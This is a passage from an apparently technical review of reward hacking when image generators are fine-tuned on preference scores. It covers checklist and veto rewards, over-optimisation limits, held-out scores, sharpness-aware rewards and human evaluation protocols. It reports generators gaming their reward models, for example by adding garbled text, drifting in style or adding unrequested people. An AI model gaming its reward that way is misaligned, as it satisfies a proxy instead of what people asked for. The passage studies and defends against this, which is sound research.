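A score can also penalise something people like. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a paper by Ba, Zhang and colleagues from the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, argues that common reward models mark down richly detailed images. These models build on the image-text matching network CLIP or a similar one, BLIP. For the prompt "a lighthouse", an image of a lighthouse at dusk with gulls and breaking waves matches less closely than an image of a plain lighthouse, because it contains a lot that the prompt doesn't mention.

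The paper expresses this as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)), where I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v|t)

Here I(t) is the information in the prompt and I(v) is the information in the image. I(v; t) is the information they share, and I(v|t) is what the image adds. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain image that shares 8 and adds 8 scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A detailed image that shares 9 and adds 27 scores 9/√360, or 0.47, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is only a rough model of the effect, since CLIP does not compute these quantities.

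To test the claim, Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from basic prompts and from versions that a language model had enriched. The enriched prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. HPS barely changed, from 0.277 to 0.276, and neither did PickScore, from 22.03 to 22.01. The researchers also paired images made from enriched prompts with ordinary images that voters had preferred in earlier comparisons. The enriched image scored higher in 53% of pairs with CLIP, 58% with ImageReward, 72% with HPS and 75% with PickScore. So the bias is clear in CLIP and much weaker in some of the preference models built on it.

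These percentages measure accuracy only if the enriched image really is better. The researchers put it at the top of each ranking by design, without a vote.

The proposed repair multiplies scores from two models. One measures how fully an image contains the prompt's content, without penalising anything extra, and the other measures the image's appeal without using the prompt. The combined score ranked the enriched image higher in 100% of pairs, possibly because the models had learned to recognise the newer generators behind the enriched images. On ordinary pairs ranked by human votes, it matched the voters' choice 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore, one of the scores it was meant to replace.

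Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred images from a generator tuned on the appeal model to those from the untuned generator 71% of the time, and to those from a generator tuned on PickScore 62% of the time.

### Checks that only take reward away

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported the opposite problem. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, on a preference score alone, the model added generic decoration and left out things specified in the prompt. The preference score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. They attribute this to the single overall score, which lets gains in beauty offset losses in faithfulness.

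Researchers repaired the reward in stages. A checklist of yes/no questions about the requested content restored much of that content, but it also led the generator to add objects that made the content easier to recognise. For example, in response to a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A second checklist therefore penalised unrequested additions. When the team applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field. They then limited it to prompts that a language model had classified as strict, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". "Cat in red moccasins" was classified as open, so the generator could add detail without penalty. This is a sensible response to Ba and colleagues' complaint, since extra detail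 is a fault for some prompts and a merit for others. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels matched the classifier's 89.5% of the time.

Next, they examined 205 failures of the best generator trained this way and found two recurring hacks. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made pictures more photorealistic when the prompt named another style. For example, a picture requested in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow looked more like a photograph. The team built a detector for each hack.

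Garbled text is visible in a single image, so the first detector uses a VLM judge to check each image for it. Style drift is a matter of degree, so the second detector uses the judge to compare the new image with one that the frozen base model made for the same prompt and pick the more photorealistic of the two. The second detector runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

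The detectors act as vetoes on the preference score:

z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score, rescaled so that 0 is the batch average, and v is 1 if a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a z of 1.5 drops to 0, but a z of −0.8 stays at −0.8. A clean image keeps its score.

The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned generator's image to the base model's on 1,000 prompts. A value of 0.5 means no improvement. The researchers ran the experiment with two preference scores, the public PickScore and one they trained on Arena votes.

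| Reward used in training | Arena preference score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Preference and requested content | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| The same, plus the check on additions for strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| The same, plus detectors as vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| The same, plus detectors as an added score | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Average of the third and fourth generators' weights | 0.660 | 0.626 |

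Most of the improvement came from the two checklists. The detectors made no measurable difference to the overall win rate. The run with vetoes won more of its comparisons on clean text, 9% against 3%, which suggests the detectors had some of the intended effect. But the paper doesn't report counts of garbled text or style drift before and after, so the evidence that the detectors worked is indirect.

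The best generator came from averaging the weights of the runs with and without vetoes. One of those runs clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run helped less, particularly with PickScore.

The 1,000 prompts were also used to pick the best of five checkpoints from each run, so every figure in the table looks better than it should. On a second set of 791 prompts, not used for this selection, the results were 0.563 both with and without vetoes and 0.601 for the average. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

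Unlike Hong and colleagues, this team also has votes from people. On Arena, the base version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133, the version with both checklists 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202, with margins of error of about 13 points. The averaged version's 69-point lead over the base model corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against it. Its 12-point lead over the version with both checklists is within the margin of error, so the votes support the checklists much more clearly than they support the detectors. Cho-Jui Hsieh is an author of both papers, so Krea's account is the only one of the three from an unconnected group.

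### The objection that every repair is another score

Critics of this approach object that each added score is another proxy the generator can exploit and covers only hacks that someone has already found.

Ban and colleagues' results support the first point. The checklist for requested content led to the wooden horse, and the check on additions led to the white background. When the detectors were used as an added score, the generator did worse than without them. With PickScore, it fell below the base model. In work outside image generation, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found two causes of such failures, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Sometimes the training judge gives credit for a criterion that other judges say the output has not met. In other cases, the rubric leaves something out, which a better judge can't fix. The wooden horse is the second kind,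 because the first checklist had no question about extra objects.

The second point is also hard to dismiss, because the team built the two detectors after training a generator until it went wrong and examining its failures. Neither detector would have flagged the horse. The researchers saw no clear hacks in Ideogram 4, the other generator in the study, and built no detectors for it. But tuning had damaged its ability to draw text, so they had to add another score for lettering.

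The best reply to the first point is that a check does not have to award points. Suppose a dull but clean image has a preference score of −0.5. If passing the detectors adds 1 point, its score rises to 0.5, and the generator learns to make more dull, clean images. If the detectors can only veto images, its score stays at −0.5. The gap in the table between vetoes (0.635) and an added score (0.526) shows that this choice matters a great deal.

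Even with a veto, an image with garbled lettering keeps its full score of 1.5 if the judge does not recognise the flaw, and training makes such images more common. ArtifactReward ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of 202 pairs before any generator had trained against it, which gives some idea of how much room for reward hacking a veto could leave.

One way to address unknown hacks is to improve the main score, which does not require naming any hack in advance. Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on increasing numbers of votes and repeated the tuning with both checklists in place. The win rate rose from 0.537 with about 10,000 preference pairs to 0.607 with 100,000 and 0.642 with more than five million. But the preference model trained on the most votes reached only 0.507 when they used it alone, so the other checks were still necessary.

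Another response is to keep repairing the score during training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* introduces Adv-GRPO, a method that updates the reward model and the generator in turn, using reference images as examples of good output. If the generator finds a pattern that scores too highly, the next update can teach the reward model to distinguish that pattern from the reference images. The paper claims this largely prevents hacking. The method should work best on faults that make a picture look unlike the references, such as a bent racket or oversaturated colour, but may be much weaker against an ordinary-looking picture of the wrong thing. CycleGAN's discriminators also learned alongside the generator, yet they did little to stop it from leaving out nuclei.

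## The view that too much optimisation is at fault

A score that is good enough at the start of a training run can stop being so, and the developer then has to keep repairing it. On another view of reward hacking, this happens to every imperfect score once training optimises for it hard enough. A better score helps, but the developer also has to limit the optimisation and watch for the point where it stops improving the images.

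The training objective shows why a fault can take over even if it is rare at first. At the objective's optimum, which real runs don't reach, each extra point of reward makes an image e^(1/β) times as common relative to the rest, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. Suppose one image in 10,000 from the starting generator has a fault that the reward model scores as a merit, giving that image 3 points more than every other image. Suppose also that a repair to the score catches 99% of these images, so only one image in a million still earns the extra points.

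| β | Share of wrongly rewarded images, original score | The same, repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.18 | 99.9% | 95% |

Slightly harder optimisation cancels even this very good repair. The example leaves out the possibility of real improvement. If some good images could also earn 3 extra points, they would take up part of the output, and a developer might find the result acceptable. But a developer who only makes faults rarer has postponed the problem, and someone still has to decide when to stop optimising.

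### Held-out scores and the turning point

To make that decision, developers usually track a held-out score. Early in a run, many ways of raising the training score are real improvements, such as clearer objects, so the held-out score rises too. Once the generator has made those improvements, further gains come increasingly from quirks of the training score. The held-out score doesn't reward the same quirks, so it levels off or falls at this turning point.

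*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores latents, the compressed numbers that many generators decode into the finished picture. The team started from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it to score images on about 800,000 preference pairs. Tuning against this reward model took about half the peak memory of tuning against HPSv3, which is based on a vision-language model (VLM).

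The team used PickScore as the held-out score. In a 150-step test, PickScore rose along with the training score, and the team saw no obvious hacking. In longer runs, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training score fluctuated or levelled off. A developer who expects hacking to produce a steadily climbing training score could miss this pattern.

By step 780 of a reinforcement-learning run, the generator had learned two reward hacks. It sometimes added people to scenes when the prompt mentioned none, and it drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not ask for realism. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score images with people higher, which would explain the first hack. The model also tended to score attractive images with small mismatches above plainer ones that followed the prompt exactly.

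A reviewer can spot a person who wasn't in the prompt from a single image, but needs to see many images to notice the drift towards anime, as with the drift towards cartoons in Black and colleagues' runs. The fall in PickScore gives the developer a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't identify either hack.

PickScore matched people's choices of image slightly less often than the latent reward model it was used to check. Its average over four collections of human preferences was 69.5%, compared with 71.5% for the latent reward model. A held-out score can be useful without being more accurate, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the score it checks.

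When methods are compared by plotting both scores over training time, a slow method can look safe because its training score hasn't risen much yet. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted the held-out score against the training score in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score and checked it with ImageReward, then repeated this with other pairs of scores. If two methods have both reached an aesthetic score of 7, the one with the lower ImageReward score has probably done more damage.

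Averages can also mislead, because large gains on some images can hide losses on others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the images that beat the untuned generator's image on every score at once. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone, 88% of its images improved on HPS, but only 8% improved on all four scores they tracked. Chance alone would give about 6%, the probability of four coin tosses all landing heads, so HPS training produced hardly any all-round improvement by this measure.

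### When the held-out score misses the same faults

A held-out score works as a check only if its errors differ from those of the training score. Suppose each score fails to penalise extra fingers in 30% of the images that have them. If the errors are independent, both scores fail on 9% of those images. The figure rises to 30% if they fail on the same images, because the held-out score then penalises none of the faulty images that the training score missed.

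Two scores can miss the same flaw if they use the same image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all build on CLIP or BLIP. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers for a sound tennis racket and a bent one, a reward model that relies on those numbers can't reliably distinguish them, whatever human votes it was trained on. Bent rackets that slightly raise a generator's HPSv2 score may therefore not lower its PickScore.

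Shared data can have a similar effect. If the voters behind two scores both liked saturated colour, both scores will probably reward it, even if their encoders differ. Shared prompts are a milder problem. PickScore is a fairly independent check on the latent reward model because the two use different kinds of encoder. But in the 150-step test, the team tuned the generator on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the collection published with PickScore, so the check may have been less reliable on other kinds of prompt.

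Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, say that checking one reward model with others is meaningful only if the models generalise in complementary ways. Their main experiments train on HPSv2 and check with PickScore and ImageReward, but all three scores have closely related encoders. A fall in PickScore during such a run is still good evidence of a problem, while a rise is weaker evidence that there is none.

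### Reward gradients and reinforcement learning

A developer can train an image generator to score higher in two main ways. Gradient methods, which include ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would change the score, which is possible because the reward model is a neural network. They then pass this information back through the generator to adjust its weights directly. Reinforcement learning uses only the score itself. The generator makes a batch of images, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

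Clark and colleagues introduced DRaFT in 2023. When they used it to tune a generator on the aesthetic score, the generator collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, January 2024) cites that result and adds examples of DRaFT and ReFL producing images with too much detail and fine-grained noise. It suggests that gradient methods are more prone to hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients.

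The team, mostly at Pinterest, offered this as a hypothesis, but their experiments give it some support. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using 1.5 million prompts, and then had five people judge each comparison on 400 prompts.

| Method | ImageReward score on DiffusionDB prompts | Place in human ranking | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL (gradient) | 1.290 | 4th of 5 | 6.9 |
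| DRaFT (gradient) | 0.818 | 3rd | 8.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 1st | 12.1 |

ReFL had by far the highest score, yet people ranked its images near the bottom. That could be due to either the method or the extra optimisation. DRaFT is a better comparison because it reached nearly the same score as reinforcement learning, and people still liked its images less. The methods also differed in other ways, so access to gradients may not be the only cause.

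The over-optimisation paper from later in 2024 shows that reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, with 2 weight updates per round of images and then with 100. Using 100 updates raised the training score with fewer images but harmed the held-out score more. At an aesthetic score of about 7, images from both DDPO and AlignProp had become alike in style, background and sunlight.

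Their own method, TDPO, uses a small extra network, the critic, to estimate a reward for each denoising step as well as for the finished image. The researchers suspected that the critic was overfitting to what it had seen early in training, so they periodically reset its active neurons to random values, which reduced the over-optimisation. Resetting the dormant neurons, which produce almost no signal, made the over-optimisation worse. They take this to mean that the dormant neurons had been limiting the critic's overfitting. That explanation is more speculative than the results, but the experiment shows that details of the training procedure can affect hacking even when the score being optimised stays the same.

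### Tiny differences become full-sized updates

One such detail is how reinforcement learning turns scores into updates. A widely used method, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and compares them with one another. Each image gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that image more or less likely:

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here r is the image's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table gives the result for two groups of four images, ignoring ε.

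| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.304 | 0.3025 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The advantages are identical, although the differences in the second group are 100 times smaller. The first group's scores may reflect a clearly better image, but the reward model rated all four images in the second group as practically equal, and training still favours the last one just as strongly.

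Differences of that size can easily be due to chance. The latent reward model adds random noise to an image before scoring it. When Liu and colleagues scored the same image repeatedly at the model's usual noise level, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15. This variation did little harm for ordinary preference pairs, where the average gap was 0.93, but it could determine the whole order in a group of nearly equal images.

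Random errors should mostly cancel out over many groups, but a small, consistent bias doesn't. If a reward model always gives 0.001 more to a picture with a person in it, normalisation can scale that up to a full-strength training signal whenever the other differences in the group are just as small. This may become more common late in training, once the images for each prompt look alike.

Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method by Yibin Wang and colleagues, changes the reward in this calculation. Kim and Sim say it converts scores into win rates, which vary more and so should make training steadier. The conversion alone would not fix the example. If the higher score always wins, the four images in the second group have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 against one another, and normalising these gives the same advantages as before. Win rates help only if the judge that compares two images is more reliable than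 the difference between their separate scores.

A developer could instead raise ε. With ε at 0.0001, the second group's largest advantage falls from 1.34 to 0.15, while the first group's hardly changes. The developer would have to decide how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

Normalising over a whole batch of prompts would also help. The Pinterest-led team did this because it could not keep separate statistics for millions of prompts. If the batch consisted of just the eight images in the table, the four in the second group would get advantages between 0.30 and 0.33, so training would barely distinguish between them. But it would make all four more likely, simply because their prompt scored above average.

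### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the most direct limit on optimisation. Reinforcement-learning methods often add clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of an image. A third option is to continue some of the original training, so that the generator keeps learning from real pictures. Liu and colleagues say that all three stabilise training and delay hacking, but they don't report by how many steps. The β example would also lead one to expect a delay.

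The KL penalty slows training because the developer has to run the frozen base model alongside the generator to measure how far the generator has moved from it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues noted that statistical evidence was lacking on how well KL penalties and early stopping work. When they tuned a generator on the aesthetic score and checked it with ImageReward, a KL penalty was less effective against over-optimisation than resetting the critic's active neurons.

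Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier version of the generator, when quality starts to fall. It saves computing time but takes people's time, because someone has to inspect the images during training. Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't scale. A held-out score can replace some of the inspection, but it then helps to choose the final generator. If a developer saves 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest PickScore, PickScore is no longer an independent check on that version, so the final test needs another measure.

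Early stopping also applies one stopping point to every prompt. Landscapes might still be improving at step 600, while portraits have been getting worse since step 300. Any version the developer keeps will then have stopped too early for landscapes or too late for portraits.

### Flattening the reward surface

Kim and Sim try to make hard optimisation safer instead of reducing it. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, as Chu and colleagues did with CycleGAN's hidden signal. If a score would drop sharply after a slight change to the image, it probably depends on something other than what people see. Their method therefore trains on the lowest score in the image's immediate neighbourhood:

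r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose image A scores 5, but a change too small to notice would lower its score to 2. Image B scores 4, and no such change would take it below 3.8. Image A ranks above image B on the ordinary score but below it on the flattened score.

Checking every possible change would take far too long, so the method uses the gradient to take one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It then trains the generator on the score at that point. A second version takes the same kind of step in the generator's weights instead of in the image, and the full method combines the two. The reward model needs no retraining.

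To test the idea, Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness, the average drop in score after such a step. As sharpness rose, the held-out scores fell, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Many things change together during training, so these correlations don't establish that sharpness causes the decline. The results of flattening are more direct evidence.

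| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPD test prompts | HPSv2.1 (training score) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised the training score and lowered PickScore. With flattening, all three scores rose, the training score most. This is evidence against the idea that preventing reward hacking always requires a lower training score. But ReFL without flattening did better than AlignProp with it, so part of AlignProp's large gain may be due to a poor starting point.

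The effect was much smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. On the same kind of prompts, PickScore was 22.40 for the untuned model, 22.37 after ReFL and 22.41 with flattening. It barely changed, although the training score rose from 30.48 to 31.43 across the three versions.

Each update needs extra gradient calculations to find the nearby low point, and the paper gives no training times, so it is unclear how much computing the method adds. The paper's human study had 17 raters, which Kim and Sim call too few for a firm conclusion. The method is also limited because small pixel changes don't remove an unrequested person, so a reward model that favours images of people would probably give every slightly changed version a high score. Flattening should work best against fine noise and other fragile patterns.

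### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that hacking results from using one target for all prompts. They write the usual loss for several scores as

L(x) = C − Σ w_k R_k(x)

where R_k is the k-th score, w_k is its weight and C is a constant that stands for the highest total. Prompts differ in how high their images can score. If the best honest image for "a grey wall" scores 0.6 and C is 1, training continues to demand points that only a cheat can supply.

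The problem arises because the loss has no stopping point. It pushes an image that is already as good as its prompt allows just as it pushes one that could still improve a lot. The value of C can't be the direct cause, because changing a constant doesn't change the gradient of this loss.

To give each prompt its own stopping point, the team generated 50 images per prompt with the untuned generator and scored them all. They kept the images on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other image beats on one score while at least matching them on the rest. If three images have the score pairs (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), the first two are on the front and the third isn't. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the front using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. The targets are realistic because the untuned generator has already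 reached them.

The full system also removes weak scores. GPT-4o checks for early signs of hacking at fixed intervals, and if it finds any, the system drops the score responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. The system dropped CLIP and HPS, leaving ICT and HP, the two reward models from the team's 2025 paper. From then on, the targets came from the best images in the current batch, so they could exceed what the untuned generator had achieved.

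The measured added time is small. Making the initial images took 2 hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step went from 6.0 to 6.18 seconds. The drop in scores is larger. The percentages below are the share of images that beat the untuned generator's.

| Training | HPS | HP | ICT | CLIP | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 88.3% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 37.1% | 8.0% |
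| HP alone | 57.3% | 90.3% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 13.7% |
| Prompt-specific targets | 61.7% | 85.2% | 56.4% | 43.6% | 17.1% |

With prompt-specific targets, the HPS result was more than 26 percentage points lower than with training on HPS alone. The CLIP result was below 50%, meaning that more images got worse than better by that score, but this is hard to interpret because detail tends to lower CLIP scores. The share of images that improved on all four scores was the highest in the study, but still only about one in six.

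### What restraint gives up

One objection is that tuning is meant to change the generator, and any limit on it slows good changes along with bad ones. People preferred images from the Pinterest-led team's reinforcement-learning run to the untuned generator's 80.3% of the time. A strict KL penalty would have discouraged Black and colleagues' generator from learning to draw a dolphin riding a bike, and a target drawn from 50 untuned images would probably have contained no successful example. Developers who favour repairing the score can add that a better score allows a longer run before the turning point, so improving it might be a better use of effort than adding limits.

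Defenders of restraint can answer that a higher training score does not show that the images are better, since the dispute is about whether the score still measures quality. The human comparisons in the 2026 paper support them. Ten annotators judged images for 300 prompts, and 74% of the time they preferred those from the generator with prompt-specific targets to those from the generator tuned on HPS alone. The HPS points that the method gave up apparently did not reflect better images.

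The preference was only 61% against the generator tuned on HP alone. In the team's tests, HP agreed with human choices 88% of the time and HPS 73%, so restraint seems to have mattered less when the score was more accurate. Both camps would predict this. However, this is a single comparison, and some of the images used to measure accuracy came from the same 2025 project as HP.

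## The view that human comparison should decide

Whether a developer repairs the score or limits the optimisation, someone still has to judge whether the images got better. Supporters of human comparison hold that people must do this, because the developer wants images that people find good and correct. Preference scores, including held-out ones, only predict that judgement, while a blind vote measures it directly. On this view, developers can still train on scores, but they have to check each score against people's judgements of images from the tuned generator.

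*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which human ratings contradicted an automatic score. The researchers collected 15,000 ratings of real photographs and of images from four generators. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the image matched its caption, the photographs averaged 4.78, Stable Diffusion 4.35 and a generator named LAFITE 3.73. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of the same match, reversed the order, with 0.76 for the photographs, 0.78 for Stable Diffusion and 0.82 for LAFITE. LAFITE's score was probably inflated because its training had used CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore.

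### A protocol for comparing two generators

A careless human study can mislead as badly as a flawed score. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them published between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 4 stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

Suppose a developer wants to compare a tuned generator with its frozen base model. A sound study would follow these steps:

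1. Choose the prompts in advance and leave out any used in training. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, recommend prompts from real users, because photo captions seldom ask for fiction. Users' prompts have their own quirks, though. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that about 15% of the prompts in one large collection named the artist Greg Rutkowski, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. A study of reward hacking should also include people, counts, lettering and non-photographic styles, where many of the documented hacks appeared.
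2. Generate one image per prompt with each generator and keep the failures. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest used the same random seed for both images, which can remove some of the luck from the comparison.
3. Hide which generator made each image, and test whether the raters can tell anyway. A tuned generator may have a recognisable look. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes a test in which a labeller saw 48 images, half from each of two models, and guessed which model had made each one. Pure guessing would get about 24 right and has less than a 2% chance of getting 32 or more.
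4. Randomise which image appears on the left, and the order of the pairs, for each rater. A habit of choosing the left image then affects both generators equally.
5. Show both images at full resolution and at the same size. If a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to 256, a finger 20 pixels wide becomes 5 pixels wide, and two fused fingers are easy to miss.
6. Ask separate questions about prompt match, visible faults and appeal, with a precise label for every answer. When Otani and colleagues replaced generic labels with precise ones, agreement rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for caption match and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
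7. Screen the raters and give each pair to several of them. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, crowdworkers who met only an age and an experience requirement gave real photographs 4.78 for realism and generated images 3.81. Workers with the platform's "Master" status gave them 4.58 and 2.65, a gap twice as wide.
8. Report the agreement, along with the instructions, the pay, and the numbers of prompts, raters and ratings.

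Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement, so researchers usually correct them for chance:

α = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of cases in which the raters agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two careless raters each mark a random 5% of images as faulty. They agree on 90.5% of images, almost always because neither marked a fault. But p_e is also 0.905, so α is 0. Krippendorff's alpha and the kappa statistics all correct for chance agreement in this way.

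A study can follow some of these steps and still be weak. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes separate questions for text accuracy and visual quality, but one of the paper's authors made all the judgements, once per comparison. Nobody can calculate agreement from single judgements, and an author may recognise the new method's images.

Otani and colleagues prefer that people rate images one at a time. They object that a comparison depends on the baseline, which soon goes out of date, and that an image can win merely because the other one is bad. They concede that comparisons are easier for raters and tend to be more consistent. Their objection matters less for reward hacking, because the base model is the natural baseline however old it is.

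### How often people agree

Reward models learn from people's votes, so their accuracy depends on how predictable those votes are. The papers behind the best-known preference scores report agreement as follows.

| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotator and annotator | 65.3% | 65.3% against annotators |
| ImageReward | Researcher and researcher | 71.2% | 64.5% against researchers |
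| Pick-a-Pic | Outsider and the user who wrote the prompt | 68.0% | 70.5% (PickScore) |
| HPD v2 | Annotator and annotator | 78.1% | 83.3% (HPS v2) |
| HPD v2 | Annotator and the averaged ranking | 85.0% | |

The rows are not directly comparable. Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when only one side calls a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8% on their data. Their outsiders were friends and colleagues who had to guess what the user had in mind. Wu and colleagues' HPD v2 collection includes images from both strong and weak generators. Agreement there ranged from about 62% to 93% depending on which two generators made the images, and was 65.2% for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A tuned generator and its base model are also closely related, so agreement on their images may be near the bottom of that range too.

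In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gave each pair to 9 to 19 annotators, who first had to pass a test. They report an average "convergence" of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, but this measure differs from those in the table. They trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. A reward model tested only on such clear cases would look more accurate than it is on close ones.

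Disagreement among people limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree. Let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A perfect reward model always picks the more popular image, so it matches a random voter with probability q. If q is 0.8 for every pair, two people agree 68% of the time and the perfect model matches a voter 80% of the time.

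The same formula can be used to calculate the ceiling from the agreement rate. If every pair in the ImageReward data were equally contentious, 65.3% agreement would correspond to a ceiling of about 78%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling would be 65.3%. Any other mixture would put the ceiling between those two figures. For HPD v2, the ceiling is between 78% and 87%, a range that includes the 85.0% agreement with the averaged ranking. Oddly, Xu and colleagues report that annotators on their 40 prompts agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than with one another. The small sample may explain this.

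If a reward model were reported to predict single votes on images like these with 95% accuracy, the result would therefore be suspicious, because some test pairs may have leaked into the training data. The highest possible accuracy rises if the test uses the majority of many votes, because a majority is more predictable than one person's vote.

Researchers sometimes treat the level of agreement among human annotators as a ceiling for automatic evaluators. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls it a practical ceiling. *NegT2IBench* (2026) explains how an evaluator can score above the human figure without being more reliable than a person. Its human figure compares each annotator with the majority of the other two, while its evaluator figure compares the evaluator with the majority of all three, which is less noisy.

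### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people prefer the tuned generator's images 55% of the time. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of comparisons needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The 0.05 in the denominator is the distance from an even split. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference takes about 190 comparisons, while detecting a 52 to 48 preference takes about 4,900.

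This calculation assumes independent votes, which in practice means one vote per prompt. Votes on the same pair of images tend to agree, so each extra one adds less information. With agreement at 65.3%, three votes per prompt would require about 420 prompts, or 1,260 votes. A developer who only wants the average preference learns more by spending money on new prompts than on more raters per prompt.

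In practice, human comparisons can use too few prompts and too few ratings per image. Otani and colleagues found that they needed more than 100 prompts to rank four quite different generators consistently, though elsewhere in the paper they say more than 500. They also collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images. When they randomly sampled only a few of those ratings, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the real photographs on caption match.

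If a rare fault occurs in 1% of images, a reviewer needs to see 299 images for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The chance that n images contain no such fault is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If raters notice only half of the faults, the number rises to 598.

Seeing a mistake once doesn't establish reward hacking, since the base model may make the same mistake. To detect a rise in the mistake's rate from 1% to 2% at the same significance level and power, the developer would need about 2,300 images from each generator.

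### How arenas turn votes into ratings

Public arenas can collect many more votes than a single study, on prompts from their own users. They convert these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, usually on the scale used in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two generators' ratings. A 400-point lead gives a generator 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. In the original Elo method, ratings change after every vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If two generators both have 1,000 points and A wins, A might gain 16 points and B lose 16. A would gain fewer points for beating a much weaker generator. An arena can avoid the dependence on order by using all the votes at once to find the ratings that make them most probable. Reward models learn in the same way, except that they score single images.

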